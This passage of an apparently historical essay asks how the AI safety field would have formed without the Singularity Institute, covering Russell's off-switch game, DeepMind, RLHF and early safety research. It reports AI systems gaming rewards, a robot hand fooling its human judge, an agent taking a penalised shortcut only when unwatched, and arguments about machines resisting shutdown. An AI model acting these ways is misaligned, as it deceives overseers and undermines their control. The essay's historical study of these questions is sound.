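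Russell therefore arrived at the question independently of the Institute, but the Institute probably influenced his conviction. He met the definition of an independent arrival in 1995, but no longer clearly met it when he began to act.

Russell at first offered a warning. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the panel, remembered him recommending that AI researchers think hard and organise themselves as well as the scientists who opposed biological weapons had done (Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*). Joy had made the same comparison thirteen years earlier. In February 2014 Russell still called the lack of a technical framework the key obstacle to research.

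### Why an uncertain machine might let people switch it off

Russell dates his main idea to a winter evening in 2014, when he was listening to a piece by Samuel Barber on the Paris Metro. According to his account in Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve human experience, and that no designer could write that down as a fixed goal. The machine should therefore never be certain that it knows what people want.

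By 2016 he and colleagues at Berkeley had turned this into a mathematical model that he now calls an assistance game. A person and a machine play together and receive the same score, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to find out by watching, asking and accepting correction. In an essay for Edge, Russell pointed out that a robot that sees its owner making coffee should learn that she wants coffee, not learn to want it too.

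The off-switch game, which Russell's student Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out with him and two others, applies the idea to the problem that defeated Soares and colleagues. Suppose a household machine is thinking of rebooking its owner's flight. It believes there is a 60 percent chance that she would like this, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40 percent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth –10. It can rebook at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her switch it off if she objects:

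- rebook at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (–10) = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- let her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off. It loses nothing if she approves of its plan, and it avoids a loss if she doesn't. The machine treats her reaching for the switch as evidence of what she wants, so nobody has to choose a value for shutdown the way Soares and colleagues did.

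The result depends on the machine's doubt. If it were certain that she wanted the new flight, rebooking at once and asking her would both be worth 10, and it would have no reason to ask. It also matters how reliable she is. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, stopping a plan she would have liked or allowing one she will hate. Letting her decide is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 – *e*) + 0.4 × (–10) × *e* = 6 – 10*e*,

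which is better than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the machine is 95 percent sure of its plan, rebooking at once is worth 9 and letting her decide is worth 9.5 – 10*e*, so it will defer only if she errs less than 5 percent of the time. In this example, the machine lets a person overrule it only when it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

A good assistant might well follow that rule, but it becomes worrying in a very capable machine. As the machine learns more about people, it becomes more confident and has less reason to defer to them. This is harmless if it has learned correctly, but otherwise its owner loses control just when she needs it. The problem is worse if the machine's initial range of possibilities excludes what she really wants, because then no number of objections will change its estimate. Ryan Carey made this kind of objection in 2017, in work connected with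 MIRI. Russell has not claimed that his approach is complete. The University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025) announced a talk in which he would call assistance games promising and discuss open questions.

### Did the idea need Friendly AI?

Early in his career, at Berkeley, Russell worked on how a program should decide what to think about. He explained the idea with chess in the *Stuart Russell* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Suppose a player has one move that guarantees a draw and another that looks worse but might win. The second move is worth studying because what the player learns could change their choice. There is no point in studying a move that is certainly terrible.

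The household machine makes the same calculation, except that it consults a person instead of thinking longer. Asking her raises the expected score from 2 to 6 because her answer could change what the machine does. Inverse reinforcement learning provided the method for learning from her behaviour, and economists had long studied how an employer can get good work from employees whose aims differ from the employer's. Russell could have put these pieces together without reading Yudkowsky.

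The problem came more from other people. "The Off-Switch Game," by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues, discusses both Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about AI systems resisting shutdown and the paper by Soares and colleagues. The Berkeley group also cited Bostrom on the problem's long-term importance when they introduced the broader assistance game.

Yudkowsky had also come close to the solution thirteen years before Russell's ride on the Metro, when he described in *Creating Friendly AI* a machine that treats its goal as a guess that might be mistaken. There is no sign that Russell had read it. The textbook passage discusses Yudkowsky's later chapter, and it mentions the designers' doubts about their work rather than the machine's doubts about its goal. If Russell reached the idea independently, that supports the convergence account somewhat. He also took the idea further,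 by putting it in a form that other researchers could prove theorems about.

Without the Friendly AI writers, Russell might have come to the subject through domestic robots. He told Quanta Magazine about a robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the cat for the children's dinner. One such accident could ruin the market, so manufacturers would have good commercial reasons to pay for research on what people value. In a comment that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute republished, he wrote that researchers would have to solve the problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems". Someone who started there would have studied how machines learn human preferences. But because the owner of a domestic robot can unplug it, they might not have asked why a machine would resist being switched off.

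### From an article to a research centre

In April 2014 Russell wrote an article for the Huffington Post with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was prompted by *Transcendence*, a film in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. The article warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever" (quoted in Pueyo, 2018, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*). Russell considers himself publicly committed from the day it appeared. The article needed no funding, but it did need Tegmark, who had written a paper with Bostrom about the risk of doomsday in 2005 and spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2011.

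Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute the same spring, with early money from Tallinn. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell drafted the letter and signed it first, and thousands of people signed after him. He wrote the accompanying list of research priorities with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who worked at Bostrom's institute.

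Elon Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. By the end of March about 300 research groups had applied, and that summer 37 projects received money, including one of Russell's. In 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.5 million over five years, which was most of its starting money.

| | Russell's part | Who paid |
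|---|---|---|
| Beijing panel, 2013 | Organiser and chair | The journal *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Huffington Post article, 2014 | Co-author | No funder needed |
| Open letter, 2015 | Drafted it | Future of Life Institute, with early money from Tallinn |
| Research grants, 2015 | One of 37 recipients | Mainly Musk, with about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Berkeley centre, 2016 | Founder | Mainly Open Philanthropy, with smaller grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute |

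Only the panel and the article involved no money linked to the Institute's circle. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had studied AI risk while reviewing the Institute. Musk's case is less clear. He knew Bostrom's book, but he also knew people building advanced AI, and one of them might have worried him just as much.

### What could Russell have built alone?

Russell described a way forward to GiveWell before any of this money arrived. About a dozen researchers would spend a week or two together working out a technical framework. They would need a few years to publish it and get some useful results. After that, a government funder such as the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the American military's research agency, might pay for a full program. He thought it possible but unlikely that either would pay earlier.

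Russell could have taken the first steps with a professor's resources. An academic journal had already paid for his panel, and Bryson reported that the hall was full on a Friday afternoon. He had students, colleagues in robotics, and a technique that other laboratories already used. A small Berkeley group working on learning human preferences would have passed the first four tests within a few years. It would probably have passed the fifth too, since Russell was still working on assistance games more than a decade after he thought of them.

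Weld and Etzioni had similar advantages in 1994 and attracted almost nobody. Russell would probably have done better, because by 2013 1,200 universities used his textbook and AI had become strong enough for his colleagues to take the question seriously. The 300 applications suggest that many researchers were ready to work on it, though some would have applied just to get a share of the $10 million.

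If the Institute had not existed but Bostrom had, he could still have interested Musk and Tegmark, and Russell might well have received a large grant from some donor. Open Philanthropy's grant is the least certain. If Bostrom had not existed either, Russell would more likely have had a modest university group working on household robots and self-driving cars, and a campaign against autonomous weapons. He would have trained a few new researchers each year. A student elsewhere who read the group's papers would have found a good problem, but to work on it would have needed a supervisor interested in it and a government panel willing to fund it.

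## Would DeepMind or deep learning researchers have founded the field anyway?

Russell doubted that government agencies would pay for safety research early on, but companies could have. DeepMind, a London company, had a founder who worried about superintelligent machines, and it built a safety team. However, that founder had known people around the Institute for years before he started the company, and they helped him find his first investor. Other machine learning researchers would probably have invented most of the methods that make AI products reliable even if they had never heard of the Institute. It is much less clear that they would have studied how people might lose control of a machine.

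### Shane Legg before DeepMind

Shane Legg got his forecast from Kurzweil, who had alarmed Joy. As a software engineer around the turn of the century, Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and estimated a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. TIME reports that he took this seriously enough to go back to university, and he began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003.

Legg already knew people close to the Institute. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, who later became its director of research, and he argued with Yudkowsky on a mailing list about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning machine. Yudkowsky claimed that a version of AIXI with limited computing time would fail a fair test that a person could pass. Legg guessed that the test involved mathematical statements of the kind Kurt Gödel had shown to be unprovable, but Yudkowsky replied that it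 did not, and that the machine would probably beat people at spotting those. They were discussing the machine's limits rather than how to make one safe, but the exchange shows that Legg was in touch with Yudkowsky long before DeepMind existed.

Legg defended his thesis in June 2008, with Hutter as his adviser. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's notice of the defense, describes the thesis as a study of AIXI. Near the end of the thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that careful preparation might avert a disaster. The Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize.

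The next year Legg presented the material to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009) focused his account, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, on Legg's last slide, the "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, and filed it under "friendly AI".

In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance that humanity would die out within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money for the problem but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He predicted that serious study of the danger would remain fringe until AI improved and people began to expect human-level machines in their lifetimes. His prediction fits the convergence account and turned out to be roughly right.

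Knowing the Institute's people did not by itself make someone share their fears. Goertzel knew them better than Legg did, but in 2010 he rejected what he called their "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably lead to disaster. *Ben Goertzel*, a LessWrong post, quotes him as saying that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for the idea. So Legg's concern also depended on his own judgement. But it is not clear that he reached it independently of the Institute, since nobody can separate the influence of Kurzweil and Hutter from that of his years of argument with Yudkowsky's circle.

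### How the company found its first investor

Legg met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do practically any mental task a person can.

The fullest account of what followed is *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. According to *Book Review*, a newsletter essay about the biography, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, who invested.

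*Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same biography, adds that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anybody else believed in it. By late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012. But if Thiel was even partly right, DeepMind, which had few choices in 2010, could have found other backers two or three years later. Tallinn, another early investor, had also come to the subject through Yudkowsky.

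Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared one of its assumptions, that the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence, an idea influenced by the Manhattan Project and the novel *Ender's Game*. These influences could have led him to care about safety without the Institute, although he would probably have had to work out the dangers for himself.

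### DeepMind's safety work

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $400 million, and *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that the founders made it promise to set up an AI ethics board. Suleyman pushed hardest for outside oversight, but it went badly. Elon Musk, who had tried to buy DeepMind himself, hosted a meeting of its safety board at his company SpaceX in 2015, which the investor Reid Hoffman also attended. Both men listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed a rival, OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed.

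The technical work went better. Legg has led a team on AGI safety, and in 2017 its members published a set of small computer games that test whether a learning machine behaves safely. In one game, the machine has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The shortest route passes over a square where it loses points, but only if a supervisor is watching. The designers wanted the machine to take the longer route whether or not it was being watched, but two standard learning algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The game put a problem from the Institute's list in a form that any student with a laptop could work on.

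Legg also chose colleagues who could take the subject seriously. He told TIME that he would raise AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. By 2023 about 600 employees, a quarter of the company, belonged to an internal AGI group he had started.

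Several of the specialists came from the same circles as DeepMind's early investors. Victoria Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and Tallinn. Jan Leike, a former student of Hutter, had spent time at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Without these organisations, DeepMind would have had to train its own safety researchers.

DeepMind is therefore at best a partly independent route to the field. If Yudkowsky alone had been missing, Legg would still have had his forecast, his theory and his colleagues, and he would probably have started a safety team once he had a company, though perhaps later than he did. In the 2011 interview he repeated his 2008 objection to working on safety without an AI design, and called it a "chicken and egg issue". If the Institute and Bostrom had both been missing, he would still have been worried but would have had few recruits, and perhaps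 no company until 2012 or 2013.

### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

Alton's *The end is nigh* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company. Altman posted this on Twitter in February 2023, when Yudkowsky was warning that companies like OpenAI would get everybody killed. Altman may have enjoyed giving him credit for that reason, but he was still a founder describing his own decision.

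His memories of the period make it believable. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," he told Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2025), and he recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. Yudkowsky was one of the few people who had by then spent more than ten years writing about AGI as a practical possibility.

Altman's tribute should be read alongside other evidence. In a February 2015 essay, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk's reasons, according to the LessWrong review, included resentment at losing DeepMind to Google and a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. OpenAI thus grew partly out of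 a reaction to DeepMind, and it might not have been founded if DeepMind had started late or failed.

This matters for the field as well as the companies, because OpenAI and DeepMind employed most of the people who turned learning from human judgements into a method for controlling modern AI.

### Teaching a machine by judging it

The method is older than both companies. In 2000, researchers at AT&T's laboratories released Cobot, a program that ran in an online text world and learned from its users' rewards and punishments. In 2008 and 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watched a program play Tetris and pressed one key for a good move and another for a bad one. TAMER learned to predict these ratings, then chose the move with the highest predicted rating. Within a few games, people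 with no programming skill had trained it to clear dozens of lines.

Knox and Stone wanted ordinary users to be able to teach machines. Other researchers had trouble putting numbers on outcomes. In 2009 a team simulating cancer treatment set the reward for a patient's death at –60, to weigh against changes in the tumour and the patient's wellbeing. Johannes Fürnkranz and his colleagues objected that any such number is arbitrary, and developed methods that need only a judgement that one course of treatment went better than another. By 2012 this "preference-based" reinforcement learning was a small academic subject, and its practitioners could see its usefulness without a theory of superintelligence.

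In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, Leike and Dario Amodei, made the approach work with deep learning. In one test they wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise and hard to define. Their system repeated three steps:

1. The robot moves about, and the system shows a person two clips of a second or two each. The person picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
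2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give every clip a score that fits these choices.
3. The robot practises movements that earn high scores from the reward model, which produces new clips to compare.

The reward model treats a choice between clips A and B as a matter of probability:

chance that the person picks A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B – score of A)).

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the model predicts about a 73 percent chance that the person will pick A. If she does, training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If she picks B, training pushes them the other way almost three times as hard (0.73 against 0.27), because the prediction was further off. After about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do backflips.

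OpenAI later used the same steps for language models. People compare two answers to a question, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Developers lower the score when the language model's writing drifts too far from how it wrote before this training, because otherwise the model may learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but lacked this training. ChatGPT, released that November, also used the method.

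### Where RLHF came from

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the earlier academic work and said their basic approach followed it. But they cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to explain why it matters that people often cannot write down what they want. The method would have existed without the safety researchers, but Christiano and colleagues developed it because they were worried about the goals of powerful machines.

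Yudkowsky, the Institute's founder, can claim little credit for RLHF. He had attacked an early relative of it, Hibbard's proposal to teach machines from happy faces and voices. When Hibbard complained, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re*, replied that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. Yudkowsky's objection to the proposal was sound but limited. In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold itself between the ball and the camera, because the person judging the clips rewarded it when it appeared to grasp the ball.

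Safety researchers may have brought RLHF forward by a few years, but hardly more. In a 2023 essay on the effects of his work, Christiano argued that RLHF had so far made little difference to what companies earned, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He expected it to become more important, but thought that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. This argument helped him answer people who blamed RLHF for speeding up AI, but the record supports it. Deep reinforcement learning was good enough to combine with human preferences by about 2015, and companies had an obvious use for the result once they began to sell language models around 2020.

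### Three faults that engineers would have found

Researchers encountered reward hacking, in which a machine earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend, well before anyone at the Institute could have pointed it out. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer and did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start and collected the reward on every lap.

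A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that a designer can avoid this by giving each position a value and rewarding only the change in value. A rider who goes from 10 metres away to 9 earns 1 point and loses it on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing. The exact formula also allows for the machine's preference for earlier rewards. This method prevents one kind of hack, but it does not help when the values leave out something the designer wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets. The boat circled a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again, without ever finishing the race. It repeatedly caught fire but still scored about 20 percent more than human players.

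Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a machine. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify the object in a photograph. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues soon proposed that many tiny changes add up to a large one. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or –0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 barely affects the total. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, which may be enough to make the network label a panda a gibbon. People who worked on spam filters had faced deliberate deception since at least 2004, so there was demand for this research from the start.

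A machine that learns by trial and error also has to avoid errors it cannot undo. At Berkeley, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) studied a rover exploring a map of Mars. Their program let the rover visit a new place only if it could very probably get back, which kept it from driving into a crater it might not get out of. Robots are expensive, so engineers have reason to want safe exploration even if they aren't worried about human extinction.

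### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four others listed several of these faults in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper is about accidents, which they defined as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They explained the paper's five problems using the example of an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Why engineers would care anyway |
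|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster | Weld and Etzioni had studied this in 1994 |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, because it loses points for any mess it sees | The bicycle went in circles in 1998 |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it cannot ask about every object | People's time is expensive |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Robots break and hurt people |
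| Distributional shift | Clean an office in a way it learned in a factory | Customers use products in places where nobody tested them |

Roytburg and Miller trace the list to different origins. They connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip maker, scalable oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence, and reward hacking with Yudkowsky's machines that pursue their goals by deception. This origin is doubtful for at least two of the five problems, since the right-hand column shows that computer scientists had found them independently. The connection better explains why somebody thought of treating the five as one subject.

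Most of the six authors had links to the people who worried about superintelligence. Amodei had joined Karnofsky's first call with Tallinn in 2011. Christiano had worked with MIRI, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported his part in the paper. Chris Olah, a researcher at Google, had attended the main 2015 conference for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good and were by then much concerned with AI. John Schulman, who had helped found OpenAI, was better known for his work on reinforcement learning.

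Some of these links were disagreements. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the record of an October 2013 meeting, begins with Karnofsky telling Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he often talked to Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the six, about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed. Amodei and Steinhardt had therefore thought hard about MIRI's work and wanted to do something else. Without MIRI they would have had nothing to improve on, but people who care this much about a problem may come to it some other way.

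"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that researchers could discuss accidents usefully without bringing in extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion vague. That let researchers work on reward hacking without accepting any of the arguments in *Superintelligence*, and it probably did more than any theorem to make AI safety a normal research topic at technology companies. It also makes the field's history harder to judge, because counting papers on robust image recognition as safety research makes the field look larger, and more likely to have formed by itself, than the part of it that deals with losing control of AI.

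### What a manufacturer has no reason to study

A company that sells robots will fix one that breaks vases, because customers complain. It has much less reason to study a machine that behaves well in every test and causes trouble only later, when it is strong enough to resist correction. Customers can't report that fault in advance, and researchers can't see it on a screen, as they could with the faults of the bicycle, the boat and the robot hand.

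In 2011, few AI developers seem to have shared the concern. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" (GiveWell, 2011). He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling an Oxford audience that people who build AI should listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them to admit he was right. Tallinn was an admirer and a donor, and he had talked to a limited number of people, but his impression matches Russell's. It suggests that building AI for a living did not usually lead people to worry about controlling it.

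Engineers would eventually have noticed a deceptive model, once models could deceive. As with the bicycle, they would have found the fault first and explained it afterwards. Most engineering becomes safe this way, and the method works if the early faults are small. People who had read Bostrom or Yudkowsky began looking years before there was anything to find, and this early start is the part of the field that product-makers were least likely to supply.

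### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, are the convergence account's most famous examples. Neither belonged to the Institute's circle. Legg told TIME that for years both thought his forecast of human-level AI by 2028 was "pretty crazy". In 2023 both began to expect human-level AI within five to twenty years and to warn about it.

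TIME's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) dates Hinton's change of mind to February of that year. He had spent his career making machines more like the brain, on the assumption that the brain was better. He now concluded, for technical reasons of his own, that digital intelligence "may be better than the brain already" and was just smaller in scale. The largest language models had roughly a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but contained far more factual knowledge than any person, so perhaps they had a better way of learning. Copies of a model can also train on different material and share what they learn by combining the changes to their settings, while people have to explain things to one another slowly in words. He was also impressed that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny.

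Hinton had worried about control before that. In 2015 he told a reporter that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, though he didn't expect that situation to arise before 2070. Around the same time, in an exchange that the LessWrong review quotes from Mallaby, he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

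So progress in AI changed Hinton's timeline, which made an old idea urgent. He might have had the idea without Bostrom, as Turing did in 1951. Since 2023, Hinton has also argued that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon realize that getting more control is useful. Omohundro and Bostrom had published that argument years earlier.

Earlier writers' influence on Bengio is easier to trace. He has written that ChatGPT made him cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years, and that he thought about his children and grandson. He also wrote that he had probably looked away before because nobody likes to think of his life's work as dangerous. He already knew the arguments when ChatGPT came out. He had signed the 2015 open letter that Russell drafted, and in 2019, when Russell and LeCun argued on Facebook about whether a machine would resist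 being switched off, he asked LeCun to answer Russell's point. After ChatGPT he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to guarantee that a superhuman machine would behave well. Safety researchers had already written what he read, and OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, might not have existed without them.

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories also includes Hassabis, Legg and Altman. Fortune (2023) noted that LeCun did not sign. He had watched the same progress as his fellow prizewinners from an equally good position, and had heard Russell himself make the argument about the off switch.

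## How much later would the field have formed?

Without the Singularity Institute, the first organisation concerned with superintelligence would probably have appeared three to five years later, and the first list of technical problems only one to three years later. The delay to the first safety team at a leading laboratory, or to a well-funded field, is harder to estimate because people who had met through the Institute helped bring about both. Most of these delays would be longer if Bostrom had been absent too.

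### Four dates instead of one

The Institute opened in July 2000, and *History of AI Safety*, an online wiki, calls it the first organisation dedicated to AI safety. Its founders wanted to build a superintelligence, so a fairer date for the start of its safety work is late 2002, when Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to build one. The nearest substitute for the Institute is Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 with its own donor.

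The technical agenda came much later, in December 2014, and by then other people had nearly caught up. Russell and two co-authors published their research priorities in January 2015, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in June 2016. Both had help from people or donors close to the Institute. But Russell had already described a plan for a technical framework in February 2014, which suggests that a technical agenda would have appeared in 2016 or 2017 even without that help.

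DeepMind had a safety team by 2017 at the latest, when its members published their test games. If the company had waited until 2012 or 2013 for its first investor, the team might have formed around 2019. Without DeepMind or OpenAI, other companies would have needed a commercial reason to hire safety researchers, and selling language models to the public would have given them one in the early 2020s.

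Musk and then Open Philanthropy gave large sums between 2015 and 2017. Musk might have given his $10 million after reading Bostrom even if the Institute had never existed. Without Bostrom, the most likely source would have been a government agency, and Russell expected such an agency to fund the work only after a few years of results.

| | What happened | Without the Institute | Without the Institute or Bostrom |
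|---|---|---|---|
| First organisation | 2000, or 2002 for safety | 2005 | 2014–2016 |
| First technical agenda | December 2014 | 2015–2017 | 2016–2017 |
| First laboratory team | By 2017 | 2017–2020 | Early 2020s |
| Large funding | 2015–2017 | 2015–2018 | 2019–2023 |

The last two columns give the earliest plausible dates, and any of them could be several years too early. They also assume that AI would have improved on the same schedule as it did.

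Without the Institute, the first agenda would have been delayed less than the first organisation, because the Institute was slow to write an agenda. A historian who dates the field from its first organisation will therefore think the Institute much harder to replace than one who dates it from the first agenda.

### Three routes and their rates

A simple model can take account of the possibility that none of these substitutes would have come forward. Suppose there were three routes to a field: a professor such as Russell, a company such as DeepMind, and an institute with private donors. Each route has a rate, which is roughly its chance of founding the field in any one year. Let the rates be 0.05 for the professor and 0.10 for each of the others. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total:

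1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 years.

Now suppose that neither the company nor the donors would have taken any interest without the Institute. Only the professor remains:

1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years.

The chance that no field has formed after ten years is about 8 percent with all three routes open and about 61 percent with the professor alone. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates. But the gap between them is why it matters who introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel.

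A route can also depend partly on the Institute. If the company and the donors would each have worked at half their usual rate without it, the total rate is 0.15 per year and the average wait is a little under 7 years. But someone who is unsure, and thinks it equally likely that both depended on the Institute completely or not at all, should average the two waits, 20 years and 4 years, and expect a delay of 12 years.

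The rates cannot have been constant. Nobody founded a lasting program in the 49 years between Turing's remark and the opening of the Institute. The chance of a gap that long would be about 1 in 200,000 at a total rate of 0.25 a year, and only about 9 percent even at 0.05. The true rate was almost certainly lower for most of that time, which fits Selman's view that AI was too weak for experts to worry.

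The rates would also have risen as AI improved. Suppose the professor's rate stays at 0.05 for ten years and then jumps to 0.5 because machines have begun to recognize images and speech. His average wait falls from 20 years to about 9. With all three routes open, the average hardly changes, since the field would probably have formed before the jump. Progress in AI therefore limits the delay, even if most of the routes depended on the Institute.

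### Inventions that several people made at once

Research on simultaneous discovery offers some evidence about rates of this kind. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable, given the railway and the electric motor.

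The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a university blog, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning that several people would make them independently. He thought the discoveries that needed a special explanation were those made only once. For example, the physicist Henry Cavendish died with many findings unpublished, and other scientists made the same discoveries without knowing of his work.

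The idea that intelligent machines might be dangerous looks like one of Merton's multiples. Turing and Good had the idea decades before the Institute, and Posner apparently reached it without the Institute's help. That supports the convergence account, at least for the idea itself.

But Merton also described how such an idea can fail to lead anywhere. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that people had noticed simultaneous discovery repeatedly over several centuries, but hardly anyone had studied it systematically. The idea had stood still, he wrote, "as though it were permanently condemned to repetition without extension". The history of AI risk before 2000 fits this description well, because each new writer who noticed the danger started almost from the beginning.

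Merton also warned that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it and failed. He argued that if too few people worked on a problem, its solution might be far from inevitable for a long time. Around 2000, hardly anyone was working on how to control a superintelligence.

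His theory of genius was that great scientists could be replaced, but that it took several lesser ones to replace each of them. Replacing the Institute might also have taken several people, whether or not its staff were geniuses. Without it, Bostrom could have supplied the argument for the danger and Russell a mathematical model of a machine that accepts correction, but somebody else would have had to build the online community that found recruits. If the field needed all three, it would not have formed until the last of them was in place.

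### How often does somebody else have the idea?

A list of inventions made independently by more than one person doesn't show how common such cases are. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that cover a whole population of ideas instead of just the famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumed that the academics were on average halfway through their projects, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 percent of being beaten over a whole project. A study of protein structures found that more than one team had been working on 2.9 percent of them.

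If a scientist abandons an idea and someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. Clancy thinks important ideas attract more people, and if the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years falls to 12 percent. The illustrative rates of 0.05 and 0.10 are based on the assumption that AI safety is more important than the average idea.

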